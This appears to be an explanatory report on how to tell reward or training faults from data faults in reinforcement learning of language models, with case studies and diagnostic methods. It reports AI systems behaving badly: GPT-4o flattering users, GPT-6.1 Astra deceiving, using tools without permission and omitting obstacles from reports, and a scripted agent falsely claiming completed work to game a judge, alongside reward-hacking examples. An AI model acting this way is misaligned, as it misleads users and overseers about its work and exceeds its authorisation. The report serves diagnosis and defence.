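In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for the memorised answers inside the network by comparing the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version trained on incorrect or otherwise uninformative rewards.

The first measure was perplexity, which is low when a model gives a text a high probability. As training with wrong rewards went on, the model's perplexity fell on the MATH-500 answers but rose on the full texts of problems and answers together. The model became more certain of the answers and worse at predicting the problems. In Llama and OLMo, both perplexities rose.

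Yan and colleagues then copied the trained model's internal signals into the original model, one layer at a time, and checked whether the original now gave the right answers. In Qwen this worked well up to layers 18 to 20, then suddenly stopped. In Llama it hardly worked at all. They conclude that layers 18 to 20 trigger recall of a stored answer, and that later layers adapt to the signal. By strengthening or weakening particular neurons there, they could raise or lower the model's performance on contaminated problems.

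The researchers could control the effect, so their evidence is more than a correlation. However, they treated a problem as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. That rule also includes problems that the model learned to solve without relying on a memorised answer, and problems where it merely learned to format its answer properly. Their comparison with partial problems supports memorisation as the explanation for MATH-500 as a whole, but it can't show which individual problems the model had memorised.

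Yan and colleagues also found a small improvement on LiveMathBench, where the model had nothing to recall. The model improved on the same problems whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. The researchers suspect that it had learned to present its solutions better. So memorisation does not explain all of the gain, even in the study that makes the most detailed case for it.

### A second test of clipping

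Chen and colleagues repeated the random-reward experiment with the original settings and got the opposite result for clipping. Their runs often improved without clipping and could get worse with it. Clipping also affected no more than 0.2% of the tokens in this model's training.

They support this with a calculation. For typical settings, the unclipped part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping, so they conclude that clipping can't provide a useful learning signal. But the size of one update doesn't settle this, because with random rewards the unclipped part points in a different direction each time and mostly cancels, while a bias from clipping adds up. If the bias has size 1 per update and the random part has size 17, then after n updates the bias has grown to n and the random part only to about 17√n, so the two are equal after 289 updates. The real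 correction may be much smaller or partly cancel too, so clipping may be unimportant, but the experiments are better evidence for that than the ratio.

In the experiments with random rewards, entropy fell when clipping was on and rose when it was off. Accuracy could improve in either case, so lower entropy, meaning a narrower range of answers, doesn't explain the gains.

Chen and colleagues doubt that contamination is enough to explain the improvements either. A version of Llama trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 also improved with random rewards, which shows that the effect isn't limited to Qwen. In one run without clipping, it went from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps, before its updates grew out of control. But the researchers report that both the original Llama and DeepSeek-R1 show contamination on MATH-500, so the improvement doesn't rule out memorisation.

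Their other comparison is harder to explain by contamination. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a smaller and possibly contaminated model, didn't improve as much in their runs. Shao and colleagues had seen it improve, though only after about 100 steps.

Chen and colleagues' own explanation is that strong models have less to lose from random rewards. If n of the G answers in a group are correct, they calculate that random rewards destroy, on average,

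n(G − n) / G

of the signal in favour of the correct answers. With 16 answers, this loss is 4 if 8 are correct and 1.75 if 14 are. That may explain why a strong model's training curve fluctuates less.

The average signal lost to random rewards, n(G − n)/G for n correct answers out of G, doesn't explain why the score goes up. It equals the full signal from correct rewards, so random rewards remove all of that signal on average, for strong and weak models alike. The formula is also symmetrical, so a weak model with 2 correct answers out of 16 loses the same 1.75 as a strong one with 14.

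### Wrong labels that were right

The random-reward experiment used no labels, so the dispute so far has not been about label quality. The wrong-answer reward, which used incorrect labels, produced a gain of 24.1 points, only 5 less than correct labels did. This result encouraged the belief that reinforcement learning tolerates bad data.

Zhu and Kang checked a random sample of 20 labels from the file of supposedly wrong labels and found that 8 were correct. They then had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem, used a program and a second model to compare the labels with those answers, and checked samples of the results by hand. They used this process to identify the 16.4% of the data that they removed, which left 12,769 problems.

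They say at least 16% of the labels are correct, and the true share may be higher. If it were exactly 16.4%, a random sample of 20 would contain 8 or more correct labels only about 1% of the time. However, a final hand check of 100 of the second model's judgements found no errors.

With the remaining labels, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than with correct ones, 10.0 lower on AIME and 8.5 lower on AMC, another competition. It did no better than with the format reward, and worse on some tests. In Shao and colleagues' results, the wrong-answer reward had led to scores about 10 points higher than the format reward. Zhu and Kang used a different batch size and learning rate, so the removed labels may not explain the whole change. Still, the model seemed to learn little beyond the format from labels that really were wrong.

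Several other results point the same way:

- Accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong labels rose, by 1.5 points with 10% wrong and 9.8 points with all of them wrong.
- With several attempts per problem, the model trained on wrong labels solved up to 6.1% fewer problems than the untrained model. Its advantage over the untrained model was limited to the first attempt.
- It earned rewards 149% higher on average than the model trained on correct labels. The wrong labels were its own most common mistakes, so it had no trouble producing them.

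An engineer watching only the reward would have thought the run with wrong labels was the more successful one.

Zhu and Kang also used random whole numbers between 1 and 1,000 as labels, and accuracy dropped far below that of the untrained model. This is consistent with the coin-toss result. A coin toss rewards right and wrong answers equally often, but a random label rewards only answers that match it, and these are nearly always wrong.

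Better algorithms didn't make up for the bad labels. Zhu and Kang tried five variants of GRPO with half the labels wrong, and all five stayed 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary GRPO with clean labels. The variants included dynamic sampling, a correction for mismatched software, and the forward correction for noisy rewards, which Zhu and Kang supplied with the true error rates. The forward correction may have failed because wrong labels are systematic errors, not random ones.

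The labels in this experiment were artificial, but Zhu and Kang's experiment on database queries tested the effect of real human mistakes. Correcting the examples improved all five models, which had between 32 billion and 685 billion parameters. Answers in both tasks are either right or wrong, so the experiments don't show whether models are as sensitive to bad labels in open-ended tasks or when each step gets its own reward.

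Zhu and Kang call the earlier findings of robustness invalid. That is justified for the claim that wrong labels work nearly as well as right ones, but their argument doesn't apply to the coin-toss result, which relabelling could not change.

### The same rollouts, two learners

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) retested random rewards on newly generated arithmetic word problems, which no model could have memorised. They used OLMo-2, an open model whose developers published checkpoints (saved copies) from throughout its training. Some checkpoints improved greatly with random rewards, so leaked test questions can't be the only cause of the gains.

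To separate the effect of the rollouts from that of the learner, they chose two checkpoints. The earlier one came from the end of pretraining, after 3,896 billion tokens. The later one had seen another 5 billion tokens of mid-training, a stage that uses more carefully selected and task-focused text. Each checkpoint generated a set of answers, and random rewards were attached to them once and for all. Both checkpoints then trained on both sets, with 16 runs of 500 updates for each combination:

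| Source of the rollouts | Learner | Score before | Mean gain | Best final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

Chen and colleagues had attributed the benefit to the quality of the rollouts, because a strong model produces fewer wrong answers that could earn a reward by luck. In each half of this table, both learners received the same answers and rewards, so the number of wrong answers rewarded by luck was also the same, but the later checkpoint still gained more. Mao and colleagues therefore attribute part of the benefit to the learner. The rollouts also matter, since both learners gained more from the later checkpoint's answers.

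Gains varied widely between runs. With the earlier checkpoint's rollouts, the later checkpoint's best run rose by 66.5 points, which accounts for about 4.2 of its mean gain of 4.5. Its other 15 runs gained only about 0.4 points on average. Without its own best run, the earlier checkpoint gained roughly 0.2, so the two learners hardly differ on those rollouts. With the later checkpoint's rollouts, the same calculation gives about 2.3 points for the earlier checkpoint and 11.7 for the later one, so the evidence that the learner matters comes mainly from this second comparison.

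The results also varied between neighbouring checkpoints. When the later checkpoint generated its own answers as it trained, it gained an average of 26.8 points over eight runs, but most of the gain came from four runs that finished between 59.0% and 77.5%. Across twelve checkpoints from mid-training, the mean change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 at only three. Someone who trained one OLMo checkpoint once, or even several times, could easily have concluded that random rewards help, harm or do nothing.

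In a second experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens, so there was nothing to solve. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, one checkpoint's score on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% after training with random rewards. When the whole prompt was random, the score stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The instruction seems to bring out a way of answering that random rewards can then strengthen.

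To describe what differs between such models, Mao and colleagues introduce reachability, the best expected score that a model can attain with a given kind and amount of further training. For a starting model m and a training budget B, it is

Reach(m, B) = max E[ score of A(m, B) ],

where the maximum is over all the permitted training procedures A, and the expectation E averages over the random choices in a run. Two OLMo checkpoints may both score 3.5% and yet have very different prospects. With correct rewards, the best run reached 8.5% from one of them and 55% from the other.

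Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so Mao and colleagues use the average gain from them to estimate how much a model can improve without that information. They describe three stages for OLMo-2. Early checkpoints learn little even from correct rewards. At the end of pretraining, correct rewards add 79.5 points on average, while random rewards add only 4.3. Once mid-training begins, some checkpoints also gain substantially from random rewards.

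Reachability describes the difference between the learners but doesn't explain it. The two learners in the crossed experiment have the same architecture. The only difference is that the later one trained on another 5 billion tokens of text, about 0.1% of what the earlier one had already seen. The cause may therefore be the data from an earlier training stage, as it was for the model that learned to answer as Alice or Bob. Testing on fresh problems rules out memorised answers, but mid-training may still have made the model familiar with this type of problem.

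### How data faults passed for a fact about training

The original study, by Shao and colleagues, was a proper swap experiment that changed the reward and kept the model, the algorithm and the test the same. Results differed little between rewards, which suggested that the reward hardly mattered for this model.

But a swap experiment can't reveal a fault that all its runs share. In every run, the model had probably memorised many of the test problems before training, and the template had lowered its starting score. Anything that got the model to present what it already knew would raise that score, even if it learned no mathematics. Correct rewards may have taught it more, but this would be hard to detect with a test it could largely pass from memory.

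Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model scores 50% on a test and can reach 70% by adapting its format and recalling answers. Random rewards raise its score to 70%. Correct rewards also teach it to solve new problems, which raises its score to 78%. Random rewards therefore account for 20 of the 28 points gained on this test, or about 71%. On new problems in a format the model already knows, random rewards might produce no gain.

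A second error affected only one of the rewards. The "wrong" file contained correct labels, which made training on wrong labels look less harmful than it was. Both faults were in the data, but they supported a general claim about training, that reinforcement learning can do nearly as well with bad rewards as with good ones. Nobody could have found either fault by studying the update rule or the training curves. Testing on a different set of problems exposed one, and checking the labels exposed the other.

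### What remains disputed

The two teams that switched clipping off got opposite results with the same model. Both saw large differences between runs, so the disagreement may be partly due to chance. They also used different training software and prompts, and this model is very sensitive to prompts.

The studies disagree on how much of the original 21.4-point gain came from memory. Both Wu and colleagues and Yan and colleagues consider memory the main cause. The code experiment and the irrelevant prompt suggest that a better format or method could account for much of the gain. These explanations overlap, because a model that has memorised a solution may have memorised the code with it. No study has measured how much of the gain each explanation accounts for.

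The gains on fresh problems are the hardest to explain. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the model may only be learning to produce answers more reliably, without any deeper change in what it can do. Chance could also produce a positive average. A model that starts at 13.5% can lose at most 13.5 points but gain as many as 86.5, so if random updates occasionally push it into a much better way of answering, a few large gains can outweigh many small losses. That would fit the wide spread between runs, but it would not explain why the later checkpoint could find a better way of answering when the earlier one, on the same rollouts, mostly could not.

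## Why the two look alike in deployed systems

The researchers who disagreed about random rewards could retrain a model with one thing changed and test it on new problems. People who use or report on a deployed system usually can't. They have to infer the cause of a failure from the system's behaviour, which often doesn't provide enough information.

### The argument from behaviour

The argument has three premises:

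1. An outside observer sees only behaviour, meaning what goes into the system and what comes out.
2. Different faults can produce the same rewards. A wrong answer key and a broken verifier affect the policy only through the rewards it receives, and those may be equal.
3. If two training runs start from the same model, use the same tasks and random choices, and give the same reward to every possible answer, they end with the same policy and therefore the same behaviour.

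An outside observer therefore can't tell from behaviour alone whether the training or the data was at fault. More testing doesn't help, because the policies produced by the two faults would also give the same answers to every new question.

Suppose two teams train the same model on the same mathematics problems, and both want it to be free to answer in fractions or decimals. The answer key should list every acceptable form of each answer, and the verifier should return 1 for any answer on the list. The first team's key stores only decimals. The second team's key is complete, but its verifier has a bug that rejects every fraction. For a problem whose answer is one half, the rewards are:

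| Model's answer | Key stores only decimals | Verifier rejects fractions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

The same is true of every other problem, so both models learn to avoid fractions and may answer 0.33 when a user needs exactly one third. By the working definition, the first team has a data failure and the second has a training failure.

Behaviour can sometimes reveal a fault. In the earlier example, where the key listed 1/3 instead of 1/2, a model trained on that key might start to answer 1/3. But the argument shows that no behavioural test can distinguish some pairs of faults. Chance differences between real training runs don't help, because both faults in such a pair lead to the same range of possible policies, with the same probabilities.

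### Two worlds with the same rewards

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, prove a related result about the learner itself. They give each state s a true reward Ṙ(s), which reflects what the designers want, and a corruption function C, which turns it into the reward that the agent observes:

R̂(s) = C_s(Ṙ(s)).

C leaves the reward unchanged in states where nothing is wrong. The paper's examples include a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then outputs the maximum reward, and the boat that circled in a lagoon to collect points. An engineer would replace the sensor in the first case and rewrite the reward in the second, but the notation represents both as states with a high observed reward and a low true one. It also covers the errors of a human supervisor who misjudges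 some situations, which the working definition would usually count as a data fault.

The impossibility result assumes that any true reward and any corruption are possible. For every world, there is then a mirror world in which each true reward x, on a scale from 0 to 1, becomes 1 − x. The mirror world's corruption function, C⁻_s(x) = C_s(1 − x), reverses the change before it does anything else, so the agent observes exactly the same rewards in both worlds:

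C⁻_s(1 − Ṙ(s)) = C_s(Ṙ(s)).

An agent acts the same way in two worlds if it observes the same rewards in both, even when the true rewards differ. Suppose the true rewards in the two worlds always add up to 1 at each step. An agent that earns a true reward of 90 over 100 steps in one world then earns 10 in the other. If the best policy for each world would earn 100, the agent's regret, or shortfall from that policy, is 10 in one world and 90 in the other. The lowest worst-case regret it can achieve is 50, by earning 50 in each world. Everitt and colleagues prove in general that every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent. For example, a robot that leaves the shower to bake cakes may be in the world where the reward for cakes is false and the reward for the shower is real.

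Knowing that corruption is rare isn't enough either. Everitt and colleagues construct a case with at most two corrupt states, many good states and no traps. An agent that maximises observed reward can do almost as badly as possible in this case, and so can one that tries to allow for corruption. With 100 states that might be corrupt, the average regret is 0.99 per step.

The theorem concerns an agent trying to learn what its designers want. An engineer looking for a fault has one advantage over that agent, because they already know what they wanted and can see that a robot in the shower isn't doing it. But the central step of the proof also applies to diagnosis. If two worlds produce the same observations, no calculation on those observations can tell them apart.

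The solution is to let the agent observe a state's reward from other states too, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning it learns the reward only by being there. Suppose there are two rooms, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one has a faulty sensor. The agent observes 0 in the first room and 1 in the second. Three of the four possible combinations of true rewards remain, because either reading might be false. Now suppose the sensor in each room reports on both rooms, and both sensors report 0 for the first and 1 for the second. These readings must be correct, because they could be wrong only if both sensors were faulty.

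Everitt and colleagues call this decoupled feedback. If at most q states give false reports, an agent can learn a state's true reward by observing that state from one known to be safe, or from more than 2q different states. With q = 2, five reports are enough, because at least three of them are true and form a majority.

Comparing several reports of the reward works for a broken sensor, whose errors depend on where the agent is, but not when every report contains the same mistake. If the designers wrote the wrong rule for the boat race, a hundred copies of the scoreboard would all show the same wrong score, and correcting it would require separate knowledge of what the designers wanted.

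### What the developers' logs can settle

The first premise doesn't apply to developers, because they aren't outside observers. They can open the answer key and read the verifier's code, and in the example with decimals they would probably find the fault within minutes. The conclusion is therefore limited to people who can see only the system's behaviour.

Logs are of limited help in telling the two failures apart. A record of answers and rewards would look the same for both teams, because the difference lies in the key and the verifier. Someone has to suspect the key or the verifier before checking it, and a large model's training involves many datasets and sources of reward. If the log stores only the total reward, it doesn't show which source favoured an answer. Some of the training data may come from earlier models, whose rewards are in other logs. After release, engineers may also lack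 permission to read the conversations in which the system went wrong.

### How OpenAI traced the goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an investigation into why the company's models, starting with GPT-5.1, mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors more and more often. The investigation took months, even with full access to the training records.

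The first clear sign came in November 2025, when OpenAI examined GPT-5.1's verbal habits because users had complained that it was oddly overfamiliar. A safety researcher had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times and asked colleagues to check them too. Since the launch, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. This didn't seem especially alarming at the time, because a single use of "goblin" in an answer does no harm and no evaluation score had dropped sharply.

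The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found it concentrated in "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT. Nerdy came with an instruction to be playful and to undercut pretension through language. It accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", about 78 times the rate per response in the rest of ChatGPT.

Goblin mentions were spread too unevenly across the personalities for a general internet trend to be a likely cause. This didn't show that training was at fault, because a model with nothing wrong in its training might also mention goblins more when told to be playful. But mentions seemed to increase from one model to the next, which made OpenAI suspect that training was amplifying them.

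OpenAI next used Codex, its coding agent, to help compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to give higher scores to the outputs with those words in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

Comparing outputs for the same task rules out some other explanations, such as that fantasy stories might contain many goblins and also earn high scores for unrelated reasons. But outputs with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, and the reward was supposed to favour playfulness. A stricter test would replace only the word "goblin" in an answer and score both versions. The 76.2% also doesn't show how much extra reward a goblin earned, because it is only the share of datasets in which outputs with goblins scored higher.

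The reward applied only under the Nerdy instruction, yet the model also mentioned goblins without it. OpenAI tracked these mentions during training, with and without the instruction, and found that both rose by nearly the same proportion. For instance, if mentions under Nerdy had tripled from 1% to 3% of answers, mentions elsewhere might have tripled from 0.01% to 0.03%. OpenAI concludes that the wider habit probably spread from the Nerdy training. This is plausible because one network produces both kinds of answer, so an update that makes a word more likely in one setting can make it more likely in others.

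### From a reward fault to a data fault

After the reward made the models mention goblins more often, some of those outputs became examples for supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI later searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become verbal tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

The recordings of the warehouse robot ramming its scale were only a symptom of the faulty reward. But if the engineers use them to train next year's robot, the recordings become part of the data the engineers supply. The new robot may then learn to ram the scale even if the scale works. Similarly, goblins were a symptom of a reward fault in the earlier models and became a data fault when they ended up in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data.

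Suppose a faulty reward raises the frequency of a habit from 0.1% to 2% of answers. The developers repair the reward but fine-tune the next model on old answers, 2% of which contain the habit, and the new model picks it up at about that rate. The repaired reward neither favours nor penalises the habit, so it remains, and the developers may conclude that the reward was never the problem. If they had cleaned the data but kept the faulty reward, the habit would have returned through new rollouts. They need to fix both to remove it, because the training failure has also become a data failure.

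OpenAI both removed the reward and filtered out training data that contained creature words. It hasn't published a test of either change on its own, so it is unclear how much of GPT-5.5's habit came from the fine-tuning data. GPT-5.5 had also started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the faulty reward may have affected it directly.

Outsiders would have found it very hard to connect the goblins to the Nerdy personality. OpenAI withdrew that personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 then mentioned goblins less often. GPT-5.5 never offered the personality, but it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had. Someone who knew only GPT-5.5 would have had no reason to suspect the Nerdy personality.

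Even OpenAI's account doesn't explain why the Nerdy reward favoured creatures. If the reward came from a model trained on preference labels, the labels might have been at fault, in which case the failure began with the data.

### User ratings as a reward

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

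OpenAI's explanation for GPT-4o's sycophancy changed within the week. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which OpenAI published on 2 May, describes several causes combined. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used memory (stored information about the user), and brought in fresher data, among other changes. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

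Suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' ratings average 0.6 for the honest answer and 0.9 for the flattering one. If ratings make up 30% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, at 0.74 to 0.62. If they make up 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.74 to 0.68. Two changes that each shifted 30% of the weight towards what users like would therefore each pass when tested alone but fail when combined. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI gives no weights.

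The ratings were probably accurate. A thumbs-up for a flattering answer correctly records that the user liked it, and other users would often give the same rating. The mistake was using the rating as a measure of a good answer, which makes this a training failure. If users had pressed the wrong button or automated accounts had supplied the ratings, it would have been a data failure, but the resulting model might have been just as sycophantic.

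OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says that ratings "likely" amplified the shift. It found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so in general. Withdrawing the update reversed all the changes at once, so it couldn't show which one was responsible. OpenAI's account doesn't report any experiment that removed the changes one at a time.

The usual checks hadn't revealed the problem before release. OpenAI's evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But that trial measured their approval partly through the same kind of ratings that the reward used, so it wasn't an independent check. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy evaluation to confirm this and went ahead with the release.

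### Faults in the serving software

Sometimes answers get worse although the model hasn't changed at all. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains why its Claude models gave poor answers to some users in August and early September 2025. The causes were three bugs in the software and servers that ran the models:

- On 5 August, the system began to send some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. At first this affected 0.8% of the model's requests. A routine change to the distribution of traffic on 29 August made it worse, and in the worst hour, two days later, the figure was 16%.
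- On 25 August, a wrong setting on one type of server occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Some answers to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code contained obvious syntax errors.
- In late August, new code for choosing tokens exposed a bug in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the hardware. The most probable token sometimes dropped out of consideration altogether.

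Anthropic fixed these problems by correcting the routing and undoing the software changes, without having to retrain a model. An outsider could easily have mistakenly blamed training or data. Stray Thai characters might suggest contaminated training text, and syntax errors might suggest a reward that accepted bad code.

The company's engineers also found the bugs hard to separate, because each produced different symptoms at different rates on different hardware. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users got repeated bad answers while others noticed nothing. The compiler bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on, and the same request could succeed once and fail the next time.

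An older workaround had hidden the compiler bug. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the most probable token sometimes went missing and added code to compensate. The following August, they corrected what they thought was the underlying cause and removed the workaround, which exposed the compiler bug. Someone who looked only at the timing would have blamed the correction.

Better access to logs might have shortened the search, but Anthropic restricts how and when its engineers can read users' conversations, especially those that users haven't reported. The company's evaluations also didn't detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Users had been complaining for weeks when Anthropic began investigating in late August.

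In this case, an outsider could have learned something by comparing Claude's behaviour across platforms, because two of the three bugs didn't affect the versions that other companies hosted. If the same model answers well on one platform and badly on another, its training is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### What else hides the cause after release

A system's users and their requests change over time. Doubling the Nerdy personality's share of ChatGPT responses from 2.5% to 5% would have increased "goblin" mentions per response by about 66%, even if no model had changed. New uses can also expose an old fault. OpenAI acknowledged after the GPT-4o episode that far more people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier. Flattery can be dangerous when someone asks about stopping medication, even if it does little harm when they ask about holiday plans.

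A deployed system also contains much more than the trained model. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) describes it as a combination of data, software, tools, memory and human oversight. In the paper's example, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, its language model presents the procedure as current, and a technician follows it, although no single part seems to have failed. Pan, Hong and Xie warn that test results are no longer valid when the model, the documents or the tools change. If a company updates several of these in the same week, users can't tell which update changed the system's behavior, and the company may not know either.

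Companies also tend to disclose little about their training, so outsiders can't suspect a reward they have never heard of, such as the one for the Nerdy personality. OpenAI admits that it didn't announce the GPT-4o update in advance, because it expected the effects to be subtle, and that it included too little about the changes in its release notes.

Changing a model's instructions can improve its behaviour while leaving the habit in the network. When employees testing GPT-5.5 in Codex noticed goblins in its output, OpenAI added an instruction to discourage goblins. With GPT-4o, it changed the model's standing instructions on a Sunday night, before it withdrew the update. An improvement after such a change doesn't mean that the original instructions were at fault. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the goblin instruction, so users could see the difference.

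### An unexplained case: GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had been more deceptive than its predecessor. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what work it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, the model also used outside tools and services without asking permission.

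Jain said that OpenAI would look for the root cause, but no explanation appears to have been published since. The successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has a related problem. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that the newer model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work.

Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at avoiding "model laziness", which means stopping before a task is complete. Jain said it was difficult to balance persistence with staying within the permitted scope. This might point to the reward, because a reward for finishing tasks with too small a penalty for exceeding the user's permission would produce both the improvement and the new problem.

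But faulty data could also produce these behaviors. The training examples might have contained many agents that continued without asking and few that stopped to check. Or the reward might have been correct, but the training tasks never required asking for permission, so the model learned the wrong goal. The published descriptions fit all these explanations.

The planned remedy is also consistent with either kind of failure. Engadget reports that OpenAI will keep the same base model and use reinforcement learning that rewards the correct behaviour. This would correct the problem if the old reward was wrong, or work around it if the fault was in the examples.

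## How to find out which kind of failure it is

Nobody outside OpenAI can tell why GPT-6.1 Astra became more deceptive. Its developers can inspect the training data and the reward, and they can retrain the model. Which they should try first depends largely on how long each takes. Rerunning an evaluation may take an hour, while retraining a large model can take weeks. The quicker tests also find faults that would otherwise spoil a retraining experiment.

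### Rerun the evaluation and the serving software

Sometimes the model hasn't failed, because a score can appear to drop when one of the tests used too few questions. One of Verma's search agents scored 66.7% on about 36 questions from TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and 55.6% on 500. The 95% margin of error is about 16 points either way with 36 questions and 4.4 points with 500.

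A larger test doesn't help if the settings are wrong. A 14-billion-parameter model that Verma had trained beat its starting model by 16.7 points on competition mathematics when both always chose the most likely token, but lost by 23.6 points when both could reason at length first. He therefore insists on running the starting model and the trained model through the same script, with the same questions, length limit and code for extracting answers. If the drop then disappears, it was caused by the measurement.

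Verma finds that reinforcement learning helps mainly on tasks that the starting model solves 20–80% of the time. If the starting model scores near zero, that suggests the tasks are too hard for it or something is rejecting its correct answers.

Developers should also check how the failed attempts ended. *How flawed RL environments can produce misleading AI agent scores*, by Mukherji, Mantravadi and colleagues, describes a model that failed 97 of 100 runs, always at the same point. The test software counted only visible text as progress, so when a step contained only reasoning, it treated the model as idle and ended the run.

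Engineers can test the serving software by feeding the same text to the served model and a plain copy, then comparing their probabilities for each next token. Verma uses this test on the software that generates rollouts, and accepts an average KL divergence of up to 0.05 per token. When he stored the model's intermediate results in an 8-bit format to save memory, the divergence was 7.61, and the most likely token differed at roughly 40% of positions.

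If the plain copy answers well and the served copy answers badly, the fault is in the serving software. If both answer well, an intermittent fault is still possible. One of Anthropic's bugs affected 0.8% of a model's requests at first, so a test with 100 random requests would have missed it 45% of the time.

### Read the rollouts that earned the most

If the failure is real, a developer can read about 30 high-reward rollouts and judge whether each one did the task. If 10% of such rollouts are false successes, a random sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one.

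False successes mean the reward favours the wrong behaviour, but they don't show why. The unit tests may be incomplete, which is a data fault, or the rule for computing the reward may be wrong, which is a training fault. If every success is genuine but the evaluation score keeps falling, the training tasks may differ from the evaluation tasks.

A total reward can hide which goals the policy is meeting. In one of Verma's runs, the reward stayed at about 0.50 while accuracy fell from 26.8% to 19.9%, because the agent was collecting reward for secondary goals such as keeping costs low. Mukherji and colleagues found an agent that made random tool calls and scored only 0.232 overall, but got full marks on one heavily weighted item. Logs should therefore store each component of the reward separately.

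Reading some rollouts with zero reward also helps, because a correct answer among them points to a wrong annotation or a faulty verifier. But readers can miss problems, especially if they judge by the same surface features that determine the reward. Comparing outputs with and without goblins, as OpenAI did, can reveal patterns that no single rollout shows.

### Audit the annotations, then test the verifier

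The sample of annotations has to be random, because a sample of suspicious entries exaggerates the error rate. If 5 of 100 entries are wrong, the true share is probably between 2% and 11%. If none are wrong, the true share could still be about 3%. A random sample of 100 also has a 13% chance of entirely missing a group that makes up 2% of the tasks, so small groups need their own samples.

Finding errors in the data doesn't prove that they caused the failure. In Zhu and Kang's experiment, 10% wrong labels lowered the model's score by 1.5 points. If an audit finds 5% wrong labels, they are unlikely to explain a drop of 20 points unless they share a pattern that the policy could learn.

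The verifier needs test answers for which the developers already know the right verdict:

- Right answers, in every format that users might reasonably choose. If the verifier rejects one although the annotation is correct, the verifier is at fault.
- Wrong answers, including ones that sound confident. If the verifier accepts one, either the annotation is too weak to exclude it or the verifier is applying it badly.
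- Empty answers. If these earn anything, the policy can learn to do nothing.

Agents that work through many steps need a more elaborate check. Centific, where Mukherji and colleagues build training environments, runs four scripted agents on each task before any real model. One does the task properly, one does nothing, one acts at random and one cheats. On a task that involved checking prices against contracts, the honest agent made 75 tool calls. The cheating agent made none and wrote a paragraph claiming that it had done and verified everything. The cheating agent got full marks on four items, and the honest agent got zero on three of those four.

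The cheating agent outscored the honest one on 13 of 16 tasks, always on items where a judge assessed the text of the answer instead of the state of the company's records. Under the working definition, this is a fault in the reward's design. Centific sells such environments and describes faults it found in its own, so these figures can't be used to estimate how common the problem is elsewhere. But any developer can repeat the test with little effort.

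Test answers should also vary in length. Centific's judge was receiving only the first 600 characters of each answer, and some scores changed when the company raised the limit to 2,000.

A verifier that passes all these tests may still accept a wrong answer that nobody thought to test, so developers should repeat the tests during training with answers from the current policy.

### Train on a small task with a known solution

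The next test checks the learning software. The developers train on a small task where they have the correct answers and know what a successful run looks like. Verma suggests Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target.

If the policy doesn't improve, the fault is probably in the update rule or the software around it, because the data and the reward are known to be good. Some of these faults produce no error message. For instance, the software may fail to copy the updated network to the program that generates the answers, so the policy's behaviour never changes and the reward stays flat.

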